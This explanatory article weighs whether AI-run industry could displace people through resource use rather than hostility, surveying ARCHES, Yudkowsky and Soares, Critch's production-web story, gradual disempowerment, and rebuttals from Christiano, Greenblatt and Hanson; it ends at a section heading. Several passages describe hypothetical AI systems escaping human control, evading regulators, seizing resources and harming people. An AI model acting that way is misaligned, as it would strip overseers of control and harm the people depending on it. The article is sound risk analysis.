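# Human displacement as a side effect of AI industrial expansion and resource use

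## What displacement without hostility means

When people clear a forest to plant crops, the animals that lived there lose their food and shelter, and most die or move on. The farmer usually has nothing against them. This is the most common way people harm wild species on land. According to *LIFE*, a 2025 paper on mapping how land-cover changes affect extinctions, agriculture threatens 70 percent of land vertebrate species and logging threatens 46 percent (many species face both). Those figures come from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of species at risk. About a million species now face extinction, and people have significantly altered about three-quarters of the land, according to *What is the evidence on indirect drivers of biodiversity loss worldwide?* (2026), the plan for a review of the social and economic causes.

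Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, ranked five causes of decline using 163 studies that each compared at least two of them. Changes in land and sea use ranked first overall, and first on land by a clear margin. Direct exploitation, mostly fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade, was a close second overall and first at sea. The other three causes were pollution, climate change and invasive species. The ranking has no separate category for killing animals as enemies, as people once did with wolves across much of Europe and North America.

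A farmer who clears a field displaces the animals living there but wants only the land. Unlike a trawler crew, which wants the fish it catches, the farmer would be just as happy if the animals had never existed. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether AI-run industry could displace people in the same way. Machines would have little use for human bodies but a great deal of use for land, water, energy and metal.

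Displacement here means that people lose the land, energy, food, water or climate they need because something else is using those things, with no intent to harm. This differs from the better-known worry about AI systems that turn on their makers. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) makes a similar distinction between the motives of people who build AI. It lists reasons why somebody might knowingly release an AI system that humanity could not survive. One is "indifference", which means pursuing some other goal, with extinction as a side effect. Another is "malice", in which an army or terrorist group hopes to control such a system and threaten its adversaries with it.

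### The argument in steps

1. Industry can grow without human labor: AI-run mines, power plants, factories and robots can build more of themselves.
2. That industry grows large against the Earth, so that its demands or its waste become comparable with what the planet can supply or absorb.
3. Whoever operates it gives little weight to what people need.
4. Nothing else stops it first, whether law, shortage or a better place to build.
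5. Therefore people lose things they need to live.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so a critic has to reject only one. The first matters because past industrialists, however ruthless, needed workers, and workers have to eat, drink and breathe. Industry that builds and repairs itself removes that check. The third can hold even if operators care somewhat about people, as long as they care more about the output or growth they would give up by leaving people what they need. If that sacrifice is tiny, even faint goodwill would be enough for operators to make it. The fourth premise is short but broad, covering everything from pollution law to the possibility that factories move off the planet.

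Critch and Krueger consider "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that transforms the whole Earth in a way people cannot stop or reverse. They argue that such changes are dangerous to people in particular because people survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, oxygen, radiation, clean water and digestible food, whereas engineers can already build machines that work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger think any one path to disaster is unlikely, but there are many limits, and changes that compound for long enough may well cross one of them. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly kill a human visitor.

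The comparison with a random planet is too strong, because an AI-run economy would grow out of one that people built, on a planet that already suits them. Critch and Krueger themselves say that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety. Still, if industry alters the air, the water or the climate, people will probably reach their limits well before machines do, so meeting the machines' needs will not keep the Earth fit for people.

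### Routes to harm, and who would be doing it

AI industrial expansion could harm people in three ways. The most obvious is physical damage. Waste heat, pollution and the loss of land make places less fit to live in, regardless of what residents own or earn.

AI-run firms could also harm people without polluting the air or damaging farmland, by outbidding them for land, electricity or grain. This harm depends on what people own, since someone with shares in the new industry could profit from the same prices that ruin a neighbor who lives on wages.

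The remaining route is large construction in space. Enough solar collectors between the Earth and the Sun would dim the daylight that crops need, even with no factories on the ground. That would take an industry enormously larger than today's, whereas AI-run industry could start outbidding people while it was still a modest part of the economy, if it needed the same scarce things they did.

The operators could be firms using AI, states using AI, or many autonomous AI systems at peace with one another. Firms need customers and answer to courts, so they have some reason to look after people, though less reason to look after those without money to spend. States can rewrite the laws that would restrain a firm, and the damage they do may fall on foreigners. Autonomous AI systems might have neither customers nor citizens. Critch and Krueger expect many powerful systems to exist soon after the first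 one, because its makers can earn money by selling copies and rival groups have a strong incentive to reproduce it. The result may not be any particular person's or group's fault. Countries keep emitting carbon because each follows its own economic interest, and Critch and Krueger think AI developers could stumble into a disaster in a similar way.

In economics, an externality is a cost that an activity imposes on others and that its operator does not pay. A power plant that warms a river pays for its coal but not for the fish that die downstream. The usual remedy is to make the operator pay through a tax, a lawsuit or a regulation, which requires someone with the power to enforce payment.

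Peace among AI systems would not by itself protect people from displacement. Suppose that each of a hundred AI systems can build a mine that earns it 10 units and does 30 units of damage. If the damage spreads evenly over the hundred systems, each mine does only 0.3 units of damage to the system that built it, so every system builds one. Each then gains 10 units but suffers 30, which gives them all good reason to agree on a limit, and capable, peaceful systems may well do so. If the same damage falls on people instead, each system is 10 units better off, the hundred together are 1,000 better off, and they have nothing to negotiate about. Better cooperation among the systems would therefore reduce the harm they do to one another but not the harm they do to bystanders. It might even speed up the expansion, since systems that don't need to arm against each other can put more into growth.

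People would gain from such a peace if it included them as parties and the systems respected their property. That would protect landowners from having their land seized, but it wouldn't protect tenants from rising rents.

### Growth, power and area

Whether industry could become large relative to the Earth depends first on how fast it grows. A quantity that rises by a fixed percentage each year grows exponentially, because each year's increase enlarges the base for the next. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the yearly growth rate. The *Statistical Review of World Energy*, an annual compilation of energy data, is now in its 75th edition. Since the first edition, world energy use has risen sixfold and the world economy fourteenfold, according to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*. On average, energy use has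 therefore doubled about every 29 years and the economy about every 20.

Short doubling times leave little time to react. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of successful coordination. Countries signed it in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Over 14 years, something that doubles every 29 years grows by about 40 percent, while something that doubled every year would grow more than 16,000-fold. People disagree about whether heavy industry could ever grow nearly that fast.

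Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which energy is delivered or used, so a gigawatt (a billion watts) sustained for a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy. Gigawatts also measure capacity, the most power a plant can deliver or a building can draw, and average use is usually well below that. Fatih Birol, who heads the International Energy Agency (IEA), expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in ten years. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) points out that consumption will not grow in the same proportion.

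World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, up 1.7 percent from the year before, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). An exajoule is a billion billion joules. That supply averages about 19 terawatts over the year, though the figure ranges from about 18 to 20 depending on how nuclear and renewable power are counted. This is about 2,300 watts per person, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body uses. Fossil fuels supplied 86 percent of the total, and roughly two-thirds of their energy is wasted in combustion, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026).

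Industry can be compared with sunlight in watts per square meter, or power divided by area. Spread over the whole globe, 19 terawatts is less than 0.04 watts per square meter, while the Earth absorbs roughly 240 watts of sunlight per square meter. Power use at single sites can be far more concentrated. *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025), an International Monetary Fund article, describes a planned campus of data centers (buildings full of servers that run AI systems) in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts on ten square miles. At full load, that is about 190 watts per square meter, not far below the average sunlight there over day and night. Solar panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity, so a campus like this on solar power alone would need panels over at least four times its own area.

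### What data centers use now

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. At that rate, consumption would double in under four and a half years. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that growth averaged 12 percent a year over the five years to 2024. The total for 2025 includes ordinary computing, but consumption by AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent that year.

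Spread over the year, 485 terawatt-hours is an average draw of about 55 gigawatts, somewhat under half of the 120 gigawatts of data-center capacity that Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026) reports from the IEA for late 2026. The 485 terawatt-hours are 1.5 percent of the 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity generated worldwide in 2025, the figure in Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), and 1.7 percent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours that Infobae gives for world consumption. They are about 0.3 percent of all the energy the world uses. Including the fuel that power plants waste in making the electricity would raise that share, though probably not above 1 percent.

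Data centers also account for a small share of the growth in electricity demand. They added about 70 terawatt-hours in 2025, out of a worldwide increase of about 800, according to figures in the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. But they use a large share of the electricity in some places. Van de Graaf writes that data centers take more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and that the cluster in northern Virginia takes about a quarter of the state's.

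In April, the IEA projected that data centers would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3 percent of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, raises the projection to 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centers. Their capacity rose tenfold in 24 months, from a very small base to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts once construction is complete. The IEA does not expect growth to continue at anything like that pace, because memory chips, chip packaging, power equipment and grid connections are all in short supply.

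None of this is yet the automated industry described in the first premise, because people still mine the copper, wind the transformers and pour the concrete. If data centers' energy use kept growing at 17 percent a year, it would match today's world energy use in about 37 years, but this calculation only illustrates compound growth and is a poor forecast. The argument depends on factories and mines that multiply without human workers. Their demand could be far larger than that of any data center, or it could never arise.

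People who accept all these figures still hold three different views. Some think displacement is likely, because growing industry under indifferent operators would eventually take what people need. Others think people would keep enough, because leaving it to them would take very little of a rich automated economy's resources. A third group thinks the harm that deserves attention is the ordinary industrial harm already under way. They disagree about how fast automated industry could grow, how much heat the Earth can shed, how much land and water people need, and what rising prices would do to them. They also disagree about whether efficiency lowers total use, whether industry would move into space, whether competition forces expansion on everyone, and how much protection conservation and law can provide.

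## The view that indifferent expansion would leave people no room

The case for expecting displacement starts with the narrow range of physical conditions that humans can survive. Critch and Krueger make this case in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, calling it the Human Fragility Argument. They argue that most possible future states of the Earth would kill everyone, so a prepotent AI system that nobody had tried to make safe would probably bring about one of those states. They add that, without a rigorous theory of what keeps people alive, it is hard to know how far safety work would lower the risk.

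The argument depends heavily on the word "prepotent". A prepotent system must change the Earth at least as much as people have so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and people must be unable to stop it even if everyone alive agreed to try. The system need not be more intelligent than people in every way. Great skill at science and engineering, great skill at persuasion, or fast replication might be enough. A virus, for example, only has to get past the immune system to kill a large animal by turning its cells into more virus.

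So the argument assumes that people have already lost control. It is about what an unstoppable transformation would do to them, and it gives little reason to expect one.

Critch and Krueger argue that many unlikely routes to disaster add up. Suppose people need ten conditions, and expanding industry has a 5 percent chance of ruining each. If those chances are independent, the chance of losing at least one condition is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But they probably aren't independent. An operator that protects the air for people's sake would probably protect the water too, and one that ignores the air would probably ignore the water. If all ten conditions were always preserved or ruined together, the overall risk would be only 5 percent, so the number of conditions matters less than whether anyone is protecting them.

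### Machines built by people, and people in shelters

The argument, like the comparison with a random planet, is weakest in its idea of an "arbitrary" AI system, because AI-run industry would inherit roads, farms and power plants laid out for human use. Critch and Krueger cite research on both sides of the question of whether careful development would be enough. Under Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", tightly coupled complex systems should be expected to fail, but other researchers have studied organizations that ran hazardous systems for decades without incident.

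AI industry would start out on a habitable planet, which gives people some protection, but human industry also started on one and has been warming it. Whether the planet stays habitable depends on whether anyone corrects such changes.

People might also retreat to sealed buildings, or to whatever regions stayed livable. Critch and Krueger note that people can already visit the sea floor and space, but only with machines to keep conditions safe. Residents of a sealed city would have to get power, spare parts and clean water from the same industry that had ruined the outdoors, or produce their own on land that industry had left alone. Shelters could save the species from extinction, but they wouldn't prevent displacement, because most of eight billion people would still have lost the land and climate they need.

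### An AI system with other goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, make the best-known argument that machines made by people could still be indifferent to them. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book's main claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

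Soares explained the reasoning in a 2025 Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* Training an AI system is somewhat like growing an organism, and developers cannot choose exactly which drives it ends up with. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat, which helped their ancestors but later led people to invent Oreos. Soares thinks that drives which look helpful in training could likewise produce different behavior once a system has more options. The system would then use the world's resources for its own ends, and, in his words, "we tend to die as a side effect".

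He grants that the helpfulness of current systems doesn't favor his theory over the optimistic one, because both predict it. He relies instead on odd cases, such as chatbots that fed users' delusions even though, if asked how to respond to such a person, they would advise telling them to get some sleep. These cases are good evidence that training misses its target, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would care nothing for people, which is closer to what the argument needs.

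Indifference alone wouldn't do any harm if the system had no use for the Earth. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one open-ended goal is enough to make a system always have a use for more resources. A person wants only so much oxygen but may never stop wanting a better world, and so can always use more. An AI system with many modest goals and one unlimited goal would be in the same position. Even a system built only to paint one car red could spend energy without end on checking the color and guarding the car.

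They compare people's prospects with those of chimpanzees. Both chimpanzee species are endangered although many people try to protect them, because other people want land and wood. People could take the chimpanzees' territory without giving up their own. Soares had made a similar point in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?* The Sun holds far more energy than the Earth's living things, but an indifferent AI system could harvest both, and it would have reason to harvest the living things as long as they yielded more energy than harvesting them used.

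The comparison with chimpanzees supports a weaker conclusion than the book's title. Chimpanzees are endangered but still exist, partly because some people care about them.

MIRI's *The Problem* describes how a system that thinks much faster than people and builds machinery that copies itself might make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste products and heat. That would require industrial growth far beyond anything on record. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively, but that figure is not an estimate of displacement alone, because it also covers AI systems that kill people deliberately, to remove a rival or to stop them from building a competing system. The displacement claim is only that a system would use up what people need because it had some use for it.

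Yudkowsky and Soares regard indifferent expansion as the main danger. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is that AI "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end". They explain that they mean their book's title the way one would mean a shout of "You'll die!" to a friend about to drink poison, not as a statement of complete certainty.

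Critics dispute several parts of the argument. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to gather as many resources as possible. A reader commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50 percent than 99 percent, and asked Soares how much an AI system would gain by killing people. The request is fair, because a gain of "more than zero" would give a wholly indifferent system a motive but doesn't settle what a system that cares slightly about people would do.

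*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a reason to expect such slight care. AI developers train language models on human writing, and their efforts to instill human values may partly work. AI could then care about people roughly as much as people would care about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses, which might be enough to keep people alive but not in charge. But in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares call it unlikely that AI would care about people even a small amount. Nobody has tested whether a system that could do without people would care about them, so confidence on either side rests on analogy.

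### Automated firms that trade with one another

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI system able to overpower everyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story that needs no such system. "Multipolar" here means having many powerful parties instead of one.

The story begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that refuse to automate fall behind. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities start to trade with one another. Other companies use robots to build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Eventually these companies form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep running without outside input. They retire nearly all their human workers on generous terms.

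At first people benefit from this. Goods are cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to bring a case against the companies, because competition law judges them largely by what consumers get. Deals happen too fast for banks, so the companies move to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their payments. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies no longer need to please anyone. Farmland, drinking water and even oxygen gradually run out.

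Critch then varied the story to see which details mattered. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers, and the ending is the same. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, so oversight keeps up at first. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either do the same or become less important. Shutting the companies down would by then mean civil war against them and everyone who depends on them.

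Unlike the single-AI argument, this one implies that repairing or switching off one system achieves little. If the pressure to produce drives events, a competitor will take that system's place. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different moments, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins, so changing the whole group's plan can be easier than keeping one member away. He recommends both making individual systems care about people and reducing the competition among those systems.

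The last step is the least convincing. Companies that belong to people have owners who eat. If the software did what its owners wanted, it would spend some of its enormous output on food and water, and the story doesn't fully explain why it would stop. Critch does write that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training, so his companies are themselves misaligned, and it is misleading to treat competition as the sole culprit. A defender could answer that each board keeps loosening its supervision because frequent meetings slow the company down, even though every board would prefer that all of them slowed down together. That could explain a gradual drift from what owners want. It is harder to believe that the boards would let it continue until the owners were starving. People with no shares could lose out much sooner. (Oxygen is also a poor example, because there is so much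 of it in the air. Farmland and fresh water are far easier to exhaust.)

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) explains who could buy the output once people have no money. In its scenario, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and become the main consumers as well as the main producers. They also come to outnumber human voters. Growing food then earns less than covering farmland with solar panels, food supplies dwindle, and some regions fill with pollution that harms people but not machines. Most of the people still alive starve within a few years of the end of farming.

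Critch and Tsimerman present this story as a possibility to prevent, and their dates, such as robots taking over most work from 2030, are best read as illustrations. They class the story as unintentional, but in it the machines still kill some violent protesters "as pests". Anyone proposing a purely peaceful version would have to explain why hungry people never fight back, or why nobody needs to harm them when they do.

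### Institutions that no longer need people

All these scenarios could happen only if governments and markets stopped working for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how that might happen without a coup or a sudden leap in AI. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because economies and states need human workers and taxpayers. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and labor has received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century.

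Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. Even murderous regimes relied on people and eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic human needs. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens a say. Companies that gained from automation could use their wealth to shape the laws that might otherwise restrain them, so if people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in another.

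The paper distinguishes "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from "absolute disempowerment", in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Absolute disempowerment might happen because AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or because supply chains that only people need decay. Displacement, as defined here, requires absolute disempowerment. A shrinking share of a fast-growing economy leads to that only if there is an additional cause, such as a shortage of land that growth cannot relieve.

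People can also live well without working. Pensioners can because they own assets, vote and have legal protection. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensions grew up in states that depended on workers, who expected to retire one day too. That is plausible, but institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and the paper doesn't include an estimate of how long these institutions would last.

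*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment or food shortages would give governments strong reasons to interrupt that progress while they still could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come after deployment, by managing how AI enters society and ensuring people's needs are met. If governments can still do that, job losses would not leave people unable to survive.

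### How much indifference it would take

The earlier example of a mine that earns its operator 10 units and does 30 units of damage to people can show how much concern for people would protect them. Suppose the operator counts each unit of that damage as *w* units of its own loss. It builds the mine if 30*w* is less than 10, which means *w* is below one-third. An operator with a *w* of one-fifth cares a fair amount about people but still builds the mine. If a far richer operator could avoid the same damage by giving up only a hundredth of a unit, it would do the damage only if its *w* were below 1/3,000.

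Yudkowsky and Soares predict that an AI system with access to the Sun's energy would still take the last of what people need on Earth. The system would therefore have to be almost totally indifferent to people, which they accept. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they point out that keeping forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, and you almost certainly don't do it. Early in an expansion, when industry is still confined to the Earth and sites and power plants are scarce, leaving people alone could mean giving up a much larger share of the available resources. Weak concern might not protect people then.

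But early in an expansion people would probably still have courts, votes and armies. Critch and Krueger avoid this problem by defining prepotent AI as unstoppable, and Yudkowsky and Soares by assuming a system that can defeat everyone. Accounts of a slower expansion need to explain why people would lose political power before they lost their farmland, since people who could still pass laws would have years to notice the farmland disappearing. The view is strongest if institutions stop being accountable to people while land and energy are still scarce. Operators could then displace people even if they cared about them somewhat, and even if no AI system were capable of taking over the world.

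## The view that people would keep what they need because it costs little

Many people who doubt that displacement is likely still accept that AI-run industry could become enormous. Some argue that people would keep what they need because the solar system is so large, others cite property law, and others cite the way rich societies have cleaned up their surroundings.

### The price of the Earth's sunlight

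The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. To find the Earth's share, imagine a sphere centered on the Sun and just large enough to reach the Earth. Its area is 4πd², where d is the distance to the Sun, about 149.6 million kilometers. The Earth blocks an area of πr², where r is its radius, about 6,370 kilometers. The share is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

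or about one part in 2.2 billion. Even that is roughly 174,000 terawatts, some 9,000 times as much power as people use now.

Suppose an economy surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, forming a Dyson sphere. If it left a gap for the Earth's sunlight, it would lose one part in 2.2 billion of its power. People would need slightly more than the gap, because the collectors would eventually give off the energy they caught as heat. A full sphere inside the Earth's orbit, radiating evenly, would send the Earth about as much power in infrared as the Sun now sends in light. Together with the sunlight coming through the gap, this would give the planet about twice its present energy and overheat it. The builders would also have to direct their heat away from the Earth, which would probably take few of their resources but would require deliberate effort.

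Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the reader who asked Soares how much an AI system would gain by killing people. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimated the gain at between a billionth and a trillionth of the system's resources. He thought the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, because expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. He guessed that avoiding this would slow the expansion by closer to a month than a year. He pointed out that people would willingly spend more than a trillionth of their income (about $100 a year for all of humanity) on all sorts of causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters. Carl Shulman, who also writes about advanced AI, agreed with nearly all of this.

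Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and that even preserving the Earth would probably mean giving up less than a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach. If those resources stayed usable for ten billion years, a one-month delay would waste only about one part in 120 billion.

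### Whether anyone would pay it

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky replies that a low price is no reason to buy something you don't want. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault won't send you that money merely because he can spare it. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect AI systems to be content with a few gigawatts, because if a company's AI took a one-kilowatt solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

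He is arguing specifically against the claim that AI systems with no concern for people would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is big. He writes that if a system did want people to live, the solar system wouldn't need to be big. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. So he and Christiano both think keeping people alive would take few resources, but they disagree about how likely an AI system is to care about people at all.

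Commenters on another copy of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (an ASI is an artificial superintelligence), thought Arnault was a poor example. One noted that he has given around $100 million to charity. Another proposed a comparison in which Arnault takes over your company, which used to earn you $77 a year, and you ask him to keep paying you that much so that you don't starve. This is closer to the human position, since people would be asking to keep something they already have. It makes a refusal seem crueler, but it isn't evidence that a machine would avoid cruelty.

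A better objection in the same discussion is that an AI system that cares a little about people may not care enough to spare them. It might be willing to pay one dollar for your survival, but if industry were taking the Earth apart, your food and oxygen would cost far more than that. Whether giving up a tiny share of a huge fortune matters to the owner depends on how the owner values extra wealth. If every doubling of its resources is worth the same to an AI system, giving up one part in 2.2 billion is trivial however rich it gets. If every extra terawatt is worth as much as the one before, the system gives up the full value of 174,000 terawatts, and it would refuse if it valued humanity at only 1,000 terawatts. People mostly value wealth in the first way, which may be why the argument appeals to them, but nobody knows whether an advanced AI system would.

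Trade might help people even if AIs were not kind to them. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and makes its own, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns for both countries and 15 of the hot dogs, and Sylvania makes the other 45 hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

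But Ricardo's law only compares trading with not trading, and a powerful industry could also take what it wants. Suppose a person's work is worth $5 a day to an AI-run firm, which could earn $100 a day from the land that feeds that person. Trade can bring the firm at most $5 a day, so the firm earns more by taking the land. Horses were in roughly this position once cars arrived.

Someone else might compensate the AI systems for sparing people. Greenblatt's candidates include aliens that the systems might meet later, but that is too speculative to count for much. A more ordinary candidate is one sympathetic AI system among many. If sparing the Earth meant giving up a billionth of all resources, a system that owned a few billionths could compensate the others, provided they kept to the bargain.

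Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about an 85 percent chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive. He puts the chance that such a motive would be insufficient at about 20 percent, which leaves roughly a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that it exists and is enough. It could be insufficient because the system is impatient, because several systems are caught in an industrial race, or because very small priorities tend never to be acted on. Although he thinks an AI could spare people while giving up almost nothing, he arrives, after some further adjustments, at a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion after a takeover would kill a large fraction of people. A reader of the notes replied that he couldn't go higher than 10 to 15 percent for the chance that AI would care even a little. All these numbers are guesses.

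Keeping people alive is also a low standard. Greenblatt points out that a system with a very weak motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in a shelter, because that takes fewer resources than preserving the Earth. Under the definition used here, that would be almost total displacement.

### Property that machines would also rely on

The economist Robin Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argues that people should worry less about what robots want and more about whether they obey the law. He compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need neighbors who respect their property. If the robots kept peace among themselves with the same law that they used with people, Hanson thinks, people could live comfortably on the income from what they owned. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*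 he adds that modest savings could support many descendants, though richer newcomers might outbid them for scarce things such as sea views. (Farmland might be one of those things.)

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons why the strong would protect the weak, neither of which depends on kindness. First, anyone who proposes robbing a minority has to recruit a majority in secret and risks punishment by everybody still loyal to the law. Second, even if the plan works, it sets a precedent, and some of the winners may belong to the next minority.

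In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive gives the example of Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all, but nobody's property would seem safe afterward. Guive wants AI systems to own property too, so that they would have something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein similarly propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages.

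A simple model shows how likely a later seizure must be to deter AI systems from taking people's wealth. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth, and AI systems can seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each system's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). If the precedent creates a chance *p* that a system will later lose everything, the seizure pays on average only if (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) > 1, or *p* < *h*. If people own 1 percent of the world's wealth, a 1 percent chance of later losing everything is enough to remove the average gain. If they own half, the chance would have to be 50 percent. Fear of setting a precedent therefore protects people least when they own a large share of wealth.

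The precedent may also not frighten anyone if everyone can see that it applies to only one group. By the 1820s many Cherokees had taken up the kind of farming that Thomas Jefferson's government had encouraged, and the Cherokee Nation had treaties with the United States. Congress still passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but later that year the state gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery. Soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

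Guive argues that removal was a bad policy even for the United States, because other tribes became less willing to trust its offers and the wars against them grew more costly. He may be right, but there is little sign that white Georgians' own farms became less secure, since it was obvious who could lose their land and who couldn't. The state also carried out the dispossession through surveys and new titles, so the property system kept working for everyone else.

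*Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns about clear dividing lines of this kind and suggests that a wide variety of robots, and mixtures of robots and people, would blur them. Guive expects something similar if AI systems join the economy gradually and work in the same organizations as people. He thinks expropriation is more likely if a powerful, separate society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and compares this to the British colonization of Tasmania. Gradual mixing would probably help, but the Cherokees had mixed considerably with their neighbors and still lost their land.

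Property law also leaves out some of what people need. Nobody owns the climate, so an industry could respect every land title and still make the land too hot to farm.

### Whether wealth brings cleaner surroundings

An automated economy might be rich enough to build homes, indoor farms, desalination plants and air conditioning for everyone. That would require owners or governments willing to pay for it, and the most encouraging precedent is that many countries have cleaned up as they grew richer. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. On a graph of pollution against income, the curve is an upside-down U. A common way to test for it is to fit the equation

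ln *E* = *a* + *b* ln *y* + *c* (ln *y*)²,

where *E* is pollution per person and *y* is income per person. If *b* is positive and *c* is negative, pollution peaks at an income of e^(−*b*/2*c*) and then falls.

In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared city air and river pollution across countries. Most kinds of pollution grew worse at first and then improved, usually before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars. For example, sulfur dioxide emissions in the United States have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1970, while the economy has more than quadrupled.

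David Stern (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, called the statistical basis for the curve flimsy. He noted that poorer countries sometimes adopt clean standards soon after rich ones do, so income may matter less than the spread of technology and rules. Rich countries have also moved some dirty production abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. The pattern is much weaker for carbon dioxide. Several rich countries have cut their emissions, but the world total is still about six times what it was in 1950. Most of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide falls on other countries and later generations, unlike smoke, which harms the city that makes it.

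Grossman and Krueger suspected that growth led to less pollution because richer citizens demanded stricter rules and got them. They didn't think it happened automatically. The people who breathed the smoke were also growing richer, and they could vote. If the new wealth belonged to AI systems, or to a few shareholders who lived far from the factories, its owners would have much less reason to pay for clean air. The historical record is therefore reassuring mainly if ordinary people keep both a share of the wealth and political power.

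### Before industry leaves the Earth

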